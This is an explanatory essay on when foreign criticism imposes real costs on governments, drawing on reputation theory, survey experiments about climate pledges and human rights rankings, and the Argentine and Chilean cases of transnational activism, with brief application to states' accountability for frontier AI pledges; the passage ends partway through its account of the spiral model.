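# How International Criticism Imposes Costs on Governments, and Who Could Penalise a State for Its AI Conduct

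## When does foreign criticism cost a government anything?

Naming and shaming, in international politics, means publicly saying that a government has broken a norm or a promise, in order to change its behaviour. Other governments, United Nations bodies, newspapers and campaign groups all do it. Some of it is routine. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, ranks countries by how corrupt their public sectors appear, and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, lists jurisdictions with weak controls on money laundering. *Shaming and Compliance*, van Erp's survey of the research on shaming, counts both as examples of the practice.

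It is not obvious why a government should mind foreign criticism. A foreign minister's condemnation takes no money from its target and closes no market. International law has no police force. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) quotes the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner as representing the mainstream sceptical view. They attribute most human rights practices to coercion or coinciding interests. Governments keep most of their treaties, but this is little evidence against the sceptics, because states are unlikely to join institutions that require things they have no intention of doing, as the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) pointed out.

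Governments do respond to foreign criticism. When the International Criminal Court considered an investigation that could have reached American citizens, the Trump administration campaigned against the court and later authorised sanctions on its officials. *Strategies of Contestation* treats the episode as evidence that even a populist government averse to international cooperation can feel compelled to respond to an alleged violation. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the court can issue arrest warrants and the administration may have feared warrants more than criticism.

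Pledge-and-review agreements depend on foreign criticism having consequences for governments. In these agreements, each state sets its own commitments and others examine whether it kept them. The Paris Agreement on climate change is the best-known example. If criticism does a government no harm, the review only records whether it kept its commitments. The other members can't easily turn to a harsher penalty such as exclusion, because it is self-defeating when a problem needs everyone's participation. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, observed that shutting a state that violated the earlier Kyoto Protocol out of future environmental agreements would harm the environment more than the violation itself.

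### The basic terms

Suppose a country has pledged to halve the sulphur from its power stations, and an international body reports that emissions have not fallen.

Compliance is behaviour that matches what an international rule or pledge requires, whatever the reason for it. Here that means emissions at half their former level, even if they fell because a recession shut the factories. An audience is a group whose reaction to criticism could cost the government something it wants, such as voters who fish in lakes that have turned acid. A channel is the route by which criticism reaches an audience and then imposes a cost on the government. In this case, newspapers cover the report, and anglers who read the coverage vote against the government.

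Reputation is what others expect a state to do, judged from its past behaviour. After the report, neighbours negotiating a treaty on river pollution may be less willing to trust the country to keep it. Status is the rank or membership in a valued group that others recognise a state as having. The country might lose its place among the environmental leaders whom others consult first. A state can have a good reputation but low status. Brewster notes that a state may meet all its obligations and still be seen as a poor global citizen because it declined to take on new ones, such as those in the Kyoto Protocol. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, complained that legal scholars used "reputation" for both reliability and honourable standing, and that nobody had yet produced a theory of how the two are linked.

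Costs also come in two kinds. Material costs are losses of money, trade or cooperation. Social costs are losses of esteem or rank, which a government may feel even when its budget does not change. A social loss can lead to a material one, as when a firm with a bad reputation loses business. Lost votes are closer to material costs, because voters can remove a government from office.

Downs and Jones also distinguish coercion from a loss of trust. Foreign governments sometimes punish a violation in one field by withdrawing something in another, as they did with sanctions on South Africa under apartheid. They imposed those sanctions to coerce South Africa, not because they had come to doubt its word on other treaties. If a government changes course after both criticism and sanctions, the criticism may have contributed little to the change.

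### Four conditions

Foreign criticism costs a government something only when an audience hears it, cares about the conduct, and can withhold something the government needs.

Van Erp describes a similar sequence for regulators who publish the names of offenders: someone detects the offence and attributes it, the news reaches an audience, the audience condemns the offender, and the offender complies. Any of these steps can fail, and some of the clearest evidence comes from tax offices. When Slovenia published its first list of businesses and self-employed people with large tax debts in April 2013, 42 per cent of the population visited the tax agency's website that day, so the news clearly reached its audience. Debts fell most in industries that sell to consumers, whose customers could stop buying from them. Greece also publishes the names of tax evaders but has not seen the same improvement,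 which scholars attribute to the public taking tax evasion lightly.

The Slovenian figures contain a warning for anyone who studies states. Taxpayers cut their debts by 8.5 per cent before the list appeared, yet 96 per cent of the businesses on the first list were still there on the second. The threat of exposure worked; exposure did not. Research that looks only at governments already under condemnation will miss the ones that behaved in order to avoid it. (Firms are not states, of course, and a customer can change shops more easily than an ally can change allies.)

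The last condition, need, is the easiest to overlook. A country may hear its distant critics but want nothing from them. Simmons observes that reputation matters little between parties that barely interact, or within a community that the would-be violator does not value much.

Because all four conditions must hold at once, they multiply. Give each a value between 0 and 1, and the share of the possible loss that a government actually faces is:

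share of possible loss = hears × cares × can withhold × government needs it

The values below are invented for illustration.

| Audience | Hears | Cares | Can withhold | Government needs it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters with a free press | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.168 |
| The same voters under censorship | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| A distant state with little trade | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
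| An audience middling in every respect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 |

Censorship lowers only the "hears" factor, but that cuts the cost fortyfold. Averaging the four factors instead of multiplying them would give a drop from 0.65 to only about 0.46, wrongly suggesting that the channel still works fairly well. Even if the other three factors rose to 1, the product under censorship could not exceed 0.02. Campaigners would therefore achieve more by helping more people hear the criticism than by persuading listeners to care. Raising "hears" from 0.02 to 0.10 multiplies the cost by five, while persuading every listener to care, from 0.7 to 1, increases it by less than half.

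This is a simplification, partly because the factors are not independent: people who care about a subject go looking for news of it. "Cares" can also turn negative. If an audience resents the foreign critic and rallies to its government, the government benefits when more people hear the criticism. Most governments also face several audiences at once, and the costs from each add up. The outcome depends on whether the total exceeds what the government gains from the conduct.

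### Other states as the audience

In the best-known theory, the cost is a weaker position in future agreements with other states. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, assumes that states are rational and self-interested, and argues that a good reputation is valuable to them because it makes their promises credible. A state that others trust can get larger concessions in return for its promises. When it breaks a commitment, it shows that it is willing to ignore the law, and other states concede less for its next promise.

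In Guzman's model, a state's reputation changes only when its conduct surprises observers. Iceland's reputation wouldn't improve if it honoured a non-aggression pact with Lesotho, because nobody expects it to invade. Neglecting an environmental treaty wouldn't hurt the reputation of a state in the middle of a civil war, since observers would already expect the neglect. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as compliance costs it no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount Y.

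If X is 10, Y is 4 and compliance costs 7, a breach damages the trusted state's reputation, and compliance improves the distrusted state's reputation. If compliance costs 15, observers expect both states to break the rule, so neither state's reputation suffers when it does. Condemning a breach that everyone expected gives other governments no new reason for distrust, and everyone can usually foresee the strongest temptations to break a rule. Guzman claims an effect only where other interests leave the decision close, and he concedes that other interests override the law more often in national security than in trade.

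Downs and Jones doubt that a state has a single reputation to lose. They compare a state to a teenager you have known for years who botches your website. You stop trusting him with programming, but you still let him look after the house. Similarly, United Nations officials knew the United States as a late payer while NATO officials knew it as a reliable one, and each group acted on its own experience. The NATO allies also fought Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia together during a trade dispute over bananas.

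Downs and Jones argue that breaking an agreement damages trust in a state's other agreements only if they face the same sort of pressures and the state values them no more than the one it broke. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American official lamented the blow to his country's credibility. German officials needed no reassurance, since they would not have thought Washington valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally. Downs and Jones therefore expect reputation to support compliance most in trade and security, and least in the environment and human rights. By the same reasoning, breaking an AI pledge would mainly reduce trust in a state's later AI pledges. It would reduce trust in the state's trade or defence commitments only if other states thought the same pressures affected them.

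Guzman replies that when a state has a separate reputation in each field, the effect of reputation is uneven rather than weak. If only trade conduct affects a state's reputation in trade, each trade breach damages that reputation more. That seems right, but the added damage matters only in fields where a state wants many future agreements.

Brewster also distinguishes a government's reputation from the state's. The state lasts indefinitely, but the people who decide whether to comply may be gone in two years, so they have less reason to protect a reputation that their successors will use. Other states also consider elections when they judge a country's reputation. For Brewster, the difficulty of repairing the damage from the detentions at Guantanamo Bay depends on what other states blamed. A new president could repair it fairly easily if they blamed the Bush administration. Repair would take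 several elections if they blamed what American voters would tolerate, and might take a constitutional change if they blamed the powers of the presidency. In that last case, no single government would have much reason to try.

Her most serious objection is that the theory of reputation explains nothing if it allows the damage to be large or near zero in almost any case. American steel tariffs in 2002, for example, broke World Trade Organization rules, and the theory is consistent with their hurting the country's credibility in every field or only in a few politically sensitive industries. The remedy is to name the audience, and what it could withhold, before looking at what the government did. Later work has moved in this direction. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of newer books, finds a step toward consensus that reputation matters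 and clearer statements of when it matters most.

### Audiences at home

Reputation among states explains compliance least well when a breach harms no foreign state. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) makes this kind of objection to Guzman, arguing that his three reasons for compliance (retaliation, reciprocity and reputation) do not really apply to a treaty like the one that founded the court. When a government mistreats its own citizens, its neighbours lose nothing and have little reason to enforce the treaty.

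Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, focuses on voters instead. In *Why Comply?* (2005), she models a government's decision to comply with international agreements as depending on how much electoral leverage domestic groups have and how much they know. An international body that cannot punish governments can still influence them, because voters learn from its monitoring what their government has done. Her example is the European agreements on acid rain. The theory covers most of the four conditions, since information corresponds to hearing the criticism and electoral leverage corresponds to the power to withhold.

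Voters may not always push for compliance, because some of them stand to lose from it. A report on sulphur, for example, can reach coal miners as well as anglers. *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai 2006) drops the assumption that the whole electorate benefits from compliance and models competing groups. Duck of Minerva credits the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin with a similar point, that an international institution may mobilise a rule's supporters, but the people who stand to lose from the rule also have a say.

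Simmons looks beyond elections. A ratified treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give courts a rule to apply, and give people a reason to organise. Whether they organise depends on how much they value the right and how likely they are to win it, so here too, people who value a right highly will not organise if winning it seems hopeless. She finds statistically that ratifying human rights treaties improves practices on average, especially in countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies. However, this finding is about treaties, which give citizens a legal text that a foreign government's rebuke does not.

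### What a state does about AI, and what its companies do

Frontier AI conduct is what a state does, permits, regulates or promises concerning the most capable AI systems. A state acts directly when its armed forces use such a system or a public laboratory trains one. It permits conduct when it lets a developer release a model without outside testing. It regulates through laws, licences and export controls, and it promises in treaties, summit declarations and joint statements. A broken promise is the easiest of these to criticise, because critics can compare the text with what the state did. Permission is much harder to criticise, because it consists of something the government did not do.

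Companies build most of these systems, and criticism of a company does not necessarily extend to its government. If a foreign regulator condemns a developer for releasing a dangerous model, the developer may lose customers and investors, but that alone does not harm its home government. In the table, the product for voters with a free press is 0.168. If only one in ten of those who hear about the company's failure connected it with their government, the product would fall to about 0.017.

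When a company is behind the conduct, critics have to show why the state is answerable for it. The state may own or direct the company, or it may have had the power to stop the conduct and not used it. The Financial Action Task Force relies on the second argument. It lists jurisdictions for their weak controls on money laundering, even though private criminals launder the money.

A government criticised over a privately built AI system can blame the developer. Morse and Pratt (2019), who studied accusations of torture against Sweden and Israel, describe accused states as first deflecting responsibility, by denying the charge or presenting the violation as an accident. The states then try to influence what others expect next, by playing the matter down or recommitting to the rule. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, describes a comparable problem in the laws of war, where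 individual soldiers can commit atrocities against their own government's policy. Blaming the developer is a weaker defence for a government that has publicly pledged to test or license such systems, because the missing test is then the government's own failure, whoever built the model.

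## Do voters turn against a policy when foreigners condemn it?

Dai's theory of compliance relies on voters siding with the international monitors who report on their government. A voter who reads that foreign governments have called her country's climate policy shameful may agree with them, not care, or resent being lectured by foreigners. Political scientists have tested these reactions mainly through experiments in opinion surveys, and have found all three.

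### Why citizens might listen, and why they might not

*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) describes three ways in which foreign criticism could make citizens demand compliance. It can inform them of something they did not know, as when anglers learn from an international report that sulphur emissions have not fallen. It can persuade them that conduct they already knew about is wrong, perhaps by presenting a missed target as a broken promise. It can also warn them that other countries may come to regard theirs as unreliable or as a pariah. An American experiment on human rights criticism gives this last worry some support, since respondents thought worse of a foreign country after reading that another country had criticised it.

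Critics can't always use all three. When people already know about a violation, a foreign report of it gives them no new information, so critics can use only persuasion and the warning about costs.

Citizens may also hear the criticism and remain unmoved. They may doubt the critics' motives, accept their own government's rebuttal, or decide that foreign disapproval would hurt them less than the reform. For example, a family notices a higher monthly energy bill more easily than a foreign minister's criticism.

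The more worrying possibility for critics is that voters will rally behind the policy. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that people often hear condemnation of their country as a threat to its status. They draw part of their self-esteem from the standing of the groups they belong to, so an attack on the nation can feel like an attack on them. Politicians can strengthen this feeling by calling the criticism an assault on sovereignty, which makes supporting the policy a way to defend the country. New Security Beat describes fears of such a backlash in the case of the Amazon fires, when President Emmanuel Macron of France accused President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil of lying about deforestation data. Opponents of this tactic warn that it can turn a public against climate policy itself.

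Criticism may also weaken a norm without angering anyone. Tingley and Tomz cite an argument by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson that publicising violations can make them look common. A citizen who learns that many governments miss their targets may conclude that missing targets is normal.

### What a survey experiment can show

Past cases are weak evidence of which of these reactions prevails, because governments and campaign groups choose whom to criticise. They may pick countries where voters were already turning against a policy, or rivals whose voters will ignore them. Whether or not support for the policy then falls, the cause may be whatever led them to criticise that country rather than the criticism itself.

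A survey experiment removes that problem. Researchers write two versions of a short scenario, one with foreign criticism and one without, and a computer randomly picks which version each respondent reads. The two groups will then be alike, on average, in party, age, patriotism and everything else. If their answers differ by more than luck could explain, the criticism caused the difference.

How large is too large depends on the size of the groups. If each group has n people, and shares p₁ and p₂ of them approve of the policy, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is roughly:

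margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

The margin of error for the difference between two groups is around 6 percentage points with about 500 people in each group, and closer to 10 with about 200. A small experiment can therefore easily miss a modest effect or exaggerate one.

The method shows how people would react if they heard the criticism, but not how many would hear it or whether they would remember it when they vote.

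### Broken promises without foreign critics

Voters may dislike a broken promise even if nobody abroad complains, and foreign criticism can only add to that. Michael Tomz, Geoffrey Wallace, Adam Chilton and others have studied international law itself using survey experiments, in which researchers vary whether a scenario mentions an international commitment and then compare support for the policy. Tomz reported in 2008 that American voters were more likely to oppose their government's policies when they learned that those policies were inconsistent with international law. Wallace used the same method to study torture, and Chilton used it to study human rights agreements. Tingley and Tomz cite Wallace's study as one of many that found citizens disapprove of noncompliance even when no one has shamed their government.

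A voluntary pledge can have a similar effect. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked 2,230 Americans to imagine the years after 2021. Some were told that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent within ten years, and others that it had refused to join. All were told that the agreement carries no legal or economic penalties. They then chose between doing nothing and passing laws that would cut emissions by 25 per cent and cost each household $32 a month. Support for the laws was 64 per cent without the pledge and 78 per cent with it.

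That is a gain of 14 points from a promise that no one can enforce. The comparison somewhat overstates the pledge's effect, because the other group read about a government that had openly refused to make one rather than a government that had said nothing. The experiment also can't separate citizens who think it wrong to break a promise from those who fear how other countries will respond.

The size of the pledge matters too, because citizens judge policies against it. When a government promised too much, support fell for ambitious policies that still missed the target. Promising too little made modest policies look respectable, and stronger ones lost support. A government that expects criticism therefore has a reason to promise little, so that critics will find it harder to call the result a failure.

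A commitment may carry more weight with the public if it is a legal one. *Public Preferences for International Law* reports an experiment in Japan on four practices that conflict with international law: whaling, capital punishment, the regulation of hate speech, and the rule that married couples share a surname. Information about Japan's legal obligations moved opinion more than information about what other countries commonly do. Foreign critics therefore seem to have a better argument when they can cite a legal obligation than when they can only cite common practice.

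### The Paris experiments

In the later study, Tingley and Tomz kept the pledge constant and varied the criticism. For their first experiment, they surveyed 2,884 Americans in September and October 2018. Everyone read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent. Tingley and Tomz then randomly assigned respondents to read that the government had passed no new laws, laws that cut emissions by 5 per cent, or laws that cut them by the full 25 per cent.

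Half the respondents read nothing about foreign reactions. The other half read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself" for doing nothing, or for doing so little. When the government had missed its target, the critics also accused it of breaking its promises. Respondents then said whether they approved of what the government had done overall.

| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
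|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

The government lost 22 points from criticism when it had kept part of its promise, and almost none otherwise. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had around 480 people and the margin of error on the 22 points is about 6, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop.

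Tingley and Tomz had expected this pattern. Citizens see both good and bad in a 5 per cent cut, and research on election campaigns shows that messages persuade ambivalent people most easily. Citizens already disapprove of inaction, so foreign criticism repeats what they think. When the government has kept its word, the criticism may seem unfair.

The result on inaction is probably not fully explained by approval having too little room to fall. Approval of 17 per cent cannot fall by 22 points, but respondents answered on a five-point scale, and those who disapproved somewhat could have moved to disapproving strongly. Tingley and Tomz reached similar conclusions when they analysed the whole scale.

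The experiment also shows how criticism changes a government's incentives. Without criticism, going from partial to full compliance raises approval from 64 to 73 per cent, a gain of 9 points. If foreign governments criticise only when the United States falls short, the same step raises approval from 42 to 73 per cent, a gain Tingley and Tomz put at around 30 points. The gain is larger because criticism makes partial compliance less popular, while approval of full compliance stays the same.

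The same figures show that foreign criticism makes a first step less rewarding, which is bad news for critics of a government that would struggle to do more than a little. Moving from no action to a 5 per cent cut gains 47 points when foreigners are silent, but only 26 when they criticise both. Criticism does make the last step towards keeping the whole promise more rewarding. It makes almost no difference for a government choosing between doing nothing and keeping its whole promise, since the gain is 56 points in one case and 57 in the other.

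None of these experiments concerned AI. If voters cared about AI as they do about the climate, a government that had pledged to test every frontier model but tested only a few would be in a similar position to the one that cut emissions by 5 per cent. Criticism would take away much of its credit for the tests it did carry out.

### Party, apology and defiance

Criticism lowered approval of the 5 per cent cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The Republican loss is more informative because Republicans are less worried about climate change and might have been expected to side with their government against foreigners. With criticism, a government that cares only about Republican voters would gain 22 points by complying fully, up from 7. The gain rose from 8 points to 32 among Democrats and from 11 to 35 among Independents.

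When foreigners criticised a government that had kept its promise, approval rose by 5 points among Republicans and fell by 9 among Democrats. The Republican rise may be a sign of defiance, but it is too small to support a firm conclusion. Still, critics who complain whatever a government does risk alienating people who think the government has done enough.

Governments usually answer their critics, and Tingley and Tomz tested two opposite replies. In their second experiment, 1,160 people read that the government had agreed with the other countries, apologised for not doing more and promised to work on reducing emissions. In the third, 1,214 people read that the government had told those countries they had "no right to meddle in our affairs" and accused them of trying to hurt or control the United States.

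For the 5 per cent cut, the apology reduced the damage from 22 points to 8, while defiance reduced it only to 16. Defiance helped among Independents and Republicans but backfired among Democrats, so a government may still find it useful if its supporters come mostly from groups that respond well to it.

An apology weakens the incentive to comply as well. If approval of partial compliance falls only to about 56 per cent, full compliance gains about 17 points instead of 30. The apology in the experiment included a promise to do better, and it is unclear which of the two did the work. Nor is it clear how long the effect would last if the government then did nothing. Recommitting to a rule, which Morse and Pratt observed among states accused of torture, is cheap the first time. (The comparison is also a little less secure than the main result, because everyone in the second experiment read the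 apology and everyone in the third read the defiant reply. Tingley and Tomz had to compare them with respondents from the first.)

The fourth experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, varied who criticised the 5 per cent cut. The critics were many countries, only American allies, only non-allies, or both allies and non-allies. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points, with no systematic difference between the groups. This is surprising because earlier research on human rights had found that governments respond better to criticism from allies. Tingley and Tomz suggest that voters might care more about whether the critics had kept their own climate pledges than whether they were allies, which would give an accused government a reason to talk about the critics' record.

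### Experiments in which criticism failed or backfired

Other researchers have found weaker effects, no effect or the opposite effect. *The Domestic Impact of International Shaming* (Koliev, Page and Tallberg, 2022) found that in Sweden, criticism over human rights had a stronger effect on support for government policy than criticism over climate change. A reply from the government seemed to soften the effect of climate criticism but made no difference to criticism over human rights. Criticism worked best on people who already favoured climate action, human rights and international cooperation, which limits its use because these are the people a critic least needs to win over.

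Results from Israel are less encouraging. The US State Department ranks countries each year on their efforts against human trafficking, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst), and in 2021 it moved Israel from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Efrat and Yair (2022), in *International rankings and public opinion*, gave each of 1,135 Israelis one of several accounts to read. Some read only that the State Department had criticised Israel for not doing enough. Others read about the demotion to Tier 2, or about an invented demotion to Tier 3. Respondents then said whether Israel should invest more in fighting trafficking, even if that left less for fighting other crimes.

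Efrat and Yair expected a low rank to increase support for action, because Israelis admire the United States and a bare grade is milder than a denunciation. With a Tier 2 rank, 45.4 per cent wanted more investment, about the same as the 46.0 per cent among those who had read only the criticism. A Tier 3 rank reduced support to 37.0 per cent, a backlash of 9 points.

By the formula above, the margin of error on that difference is also about 9 points. Efrat and Yair report a p-value of 0.057, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 6 per cent of the time even if the ranking had no effect. The backlash became clearer when they adjusted for respondents' religiosity, politics and other traits, but one result from one survey is weak evidence on its own.

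Among respondents who read about Tier 3, support recovered to about 45 per cent when they also read that India, Nigeria and Kazakhstan were in the same tier as Israel. This suggests that status was involved. These respondents may have wanted to distance Israel from countries they looked down on, or been comforted that Israel had not been singled out. Efrat and Yair consider both explanations, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

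Americans can react defiantly too. Efrat and Yair describe a 2022 experiment by Greenhill and Reiter in which respondents were less likely to support ending prolonged solitary confinement in American prisons after reading that non-governmental organisations had criticised it. Dislike of the organisations did not seem to be the reason, which counts against the idea that only hostile critics provoke a backlash.

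In *Whose critique matters?*, Abramson, Menon and Gitlin (2025) compared different critics of Israel's human rights record. Criticism from foreigners and the diaspora produced a backlash, while criticism from Israelis did not. Tingley and Tomz had compared only foreign critics, so they could not have found this difference.

Foreign praise may sometimes increase public support for a policy when criticism does not. In another American experiment, respondents considered a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons. Praise from other countries increased support for joining it, and criticism did not.

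### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their comparison groups read different things. Tingley and Tomz compared people who read criticism with people who read none. In Efrat and Yair's experiment, everyone read that the United States disapproved, and only some also read about a bad rank. Their experiment therefore measured what a bad rank adds to criticism, and could not show whether the criticism itself had persuaded some Israelis.

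The researchers also asked different questions, and whether a result counts as a backlash can depend on the question. A person can think that her government did badly and still not want the police to take resources from other crimes. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones 2026) separates opinions on the criticised policy, opinions on the government in general and support for further scrutiny, which need not move together. In its experiment on American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, some respondents became more satisfied with their government and more willing to see an independent inquiry, while their view of the COVID-19 policy barely changed.

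The Paris scenario also favoured critics because the government had missed, by a wide margin, a numerical target it had set itself. By contrast, the trafficking standards are set by the US State Department, and the government in the explosive weapons experiment had not joined the treaty, so critics could not accuse it of a breach. A pledge by itself changes what citizens want from their government, so critics who can point to one start with an advantage.

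The subject of the criticism may affect how people respond, but the evidence conflicts. Efrat and Yair suggest that people accept criticism more readily on the economy or the environment than on human rights, where it portrays their country as cruel. The Swedish results suggest the opposite. Perhaps a country's experience of being criticised matters more than the topic. Efrat and Yair acknowledge that Israelis may be less patient with international criticism because their country faces it constantly.

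The most plausible interpretation of the experiments is that foreign criticism moves voters most when their government has made its own promise and only partly kept it. This is uncertain because the experiments differ in country, topic, critic and question all at once. To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary these one at a time in the same survey.

### From the survey to the election

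Respondents in the Paris experiments could hardly miss the criticism. It appeared on its own page of the questionnaire, which is reproduced in the *Appendix to “The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support”*. Respondents then had to say whether other countries had criticised the United States and write down what those countries had said. A final page repeated the criticism just before the question about approval. The main analysis left out people who got more than a fifth of the comprehension questions wrong, but including them led to similar conclusions.

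Outside a survey, nobody asks voters about foreign criticism. Tingley and Tomz say their results show potential effects, meaning how citizens would react if they learned of the criticism. Foreign voices appear quite often in American news, but many people do not follow the news.

Suppose that one citizen in five hears the criticism and reacts as the respondents did, while the others do not react at all. The effect on the whole public is then:

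0.2 × 22 points = 4.4 points

Approval of partial compliance falls from 64 per cent to about 60, rather than to 42. The gain from complying fully rises from 9 points to about 13, rather than to 30. An apology would reduce the loss from 4.4 points to 1.6, which most governments would not notice in their polls.

This calculation assumes that the people who hear the criticism are like everyone else, and they may not be. Suppose half of a country's voters are open to foreign critics and half resent them. Hearing the criticism lowers approval by 20 points in the open half and raises it by 10 points in the resentful half.

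| Who hears the criticism | Change in approval across the whole public |
|---|---|
| Everyone, as in a survey experiment | −5 points |
| Only the open half | −10 points |
| Only the resentful half | +5 points |

A survey experiment in this country would correctly measure a 5-point fall in support. The criticism could still lower support by twice as much, or raise it, depending on which newspapers carried the story.

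Gruffydd-Jones found that this kind of selection matters. In June 2021 he asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they would like to read. The articles covered American condemnation of China's COVID-19 response, vaccination of foreign students, and monster films. A computer then assigned each person either the criticism or the film article, regardless of their choice. About a third had chosen the criticism, and they were less nationalistic than the rest. Reading it had no effect on them, but it increased support for the government among people who had not chosen it.

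An ordinary survey experiment would have shown the article to willing and unwilling readers alike and reported a backlash. There would have been no backlash if only willing readers had seen it. Gruffydd-Jones concludes that experiments may overstate backlash because most foreign criticism reaches only the few people who look for it. The same problem applies to experiments with favourable results, though a study of Chinese internet users can't show which Americans would read about a missed climate target or how they would react.

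A voter who hears the criticism and changes her mind about the policy may still vote the same way. Tingley and Tomz asked about the government's conduct on climate, but note that the effects might have been smaller on approval of particular politicians, which depends on much else. If one in ten of the people who account for the 4.4-point fall voted differently as a result, the government would lose about 0.4 per cent of the electorate. That could decide a very close election, but few governments would change an expensive policy to avoid such a small loss.

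If an opposition party repeated the foreign complaint until three in five voters had heard it, the government's loss of approval would grow to about 13 points, provided the new listeners reacted like the earlier ones. But wider publicity also reaches people who would otherwise have avoided the story, and in the Chinese experiment they were the ones who rallied to their government. The opposition would do better to present the complaint as its own if voters elsewhere resemble the Israelis who resented criticism from abroad but not from their fellow citizens.

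## How can activists use foreign allies to press their own government?

An opposition party can repeat a foreign complaint only where the government tolerates an opposition. Elsewhere, a government may jail its critics or close their newspapers, and citizens who disapprove have no real election in which to vote against it. Activists in such countries have sometimes bypassed their government by seeking allies abroad.

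Local activists who get nowhere with their own government can send evidence to campaign groups in other countries. Those groups take it to foreign governments and international organisations, which then press the activists' government. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *Activists beyond Borders*, called this the boomerang pattern. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes such advocacy as moving from local to international and back to local. Murdie and Bhasin (2010), in *Aiding and Abetting*, point out that the foreign groups also give the activists money, contacts and information, so the government faces pressure at home as well as from abroad.

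In the boomerang strategy, activists seek pressure from a foreign government instead of from voters at home. A general who has abolished elections needs little from voters, but he may need weapons, loans or recognition from a foreign government. The activists have to inform that government of the abuse and persuade it to care.

### Four tactics

Keck and Sikkink describe four tactics, and activists against the military government that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 used at least three of them.

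Information politics means getting credible facts quickly to people who can use them. Amnesty International, a human rights organisation, sent a mission to Argentina in November 1976 and published the names of people who had disappeared. A list of names is harder to dismiss than a general accusation, because the government has to explain where each person is.

Symbolic politics makes a cause understandable to a distant audience. Mothers of the disappeared marched in white headscarves around the Plaza de Mayo, the square in front of Argentina's presidential palace. Someone in Paris who knew nothing about the country's politics could understand that these women were asking where their children were.

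In leverage politics, activists recruit someone with power over the target government. Argentine activists had no such power themselves, but the United States could withhold military aid and export credit. The junta agreed to admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a regional monitoring body, as part of a bargain to release American credit. Leverage can also be moral, when a government wants observers to think well of it.

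In accountability politics, activists hold a government to something it has already said. Keck and Sikkink's main example comes from the Soviet bloc, whose governments signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 mainly to secure recognition of Europe's borders. The Act also contained promises on human rights. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor whether those promises were kept, and Western governments raised its findings at later conferences.

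Foreign help does not go to everyone who asks for it. Keck and Sikkink assume that values motivate international groups more than money does, but Murdie and Bhasin cite critics who say that these groups often put Western donors' concerns first, and that some local movements attract donors more easily than others. Even the worst abuses may therefore bring no foreign pressure if the victims have no photogenic symbol or nobody who speaks English.

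### Five phases, and Chile's passage through them

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink (1999), in *The Power of Human Rights*, linked repeated boomerangs into a longer process called the spiral model, which has five phases, from repression to rule-consistent behaviour. Chile went through all five after the coup of September 1973, although the phases overlapped.

In the first phase, repression, a government silences its opponents by killing or imprisoning them. Little happens abroad until someone documents the abuse. In Chile, the churches did this. In October 1973 they formed a committee to help prisoners and their families. When General Augusto Pinochet forced it to close, the Catholic archbishop of Santiago set up his own office, the Vicariate of Solidarity. Evidence from both organisations reached foreign churches, Amnesty International and the United Nations.

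Foreign groups and governments then take up the case, and the accused government replies that its treatment of its own citizens is none of their business. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink treat this second phase, denial, as progress, because a government that did not care about its critics would not answer them. Denial also gives the government a nationalist argument at home. Pinochet's government in Chile cancelled a visit by a UN working group in 1975. In January 1978, after another UN condemnation, Pinochet held a national vote asking Chileans to support him against "international aggression". He officially won about 75 per cent, but there was no electoral register and no free press.

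Denial stops helping a government when the pressure lasts and the government needs something from those applying it. By then the US Congress had cut off military aid to Chile, and Chilean agents had made matters worse by killing Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, with a car bomb in Washington.

In the third phase the government makes tactical concessions, which are limited steps to quiet its critics. It hopes to recover aid or end an embarrassing debate without giving up power. Chile dissolved its secret police in August 1977, though it created a replacement, and admitted the UN working group in July 1978. Such concessions matter mainly because they give domestic groups room to organise. If those groups grow, they become the main source of pressure, with foreign allies supporting them. Chileans began mass protests against the government in 1983, but an economic collapse did much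 to provoke them, so foreign support was at most part of the cause.

The fourth phase, prescriptive status, begins when the government accepts the rule as valid, even if its police still break it. It ratifies treaties, changes laws, creates bodies to hear complaints, and describes the rule the same way to foreigners and its own citizens. In return it gains acceptance abroad and legitimacy at home. Often a new government takes this step. Pinochet's government ratified the UN Convention Against Torture in September 1988, but it was the elected president Patricio Aylwin, in office from March 1990, who appointed a commission to establish what had happened to the dead and disappeared.

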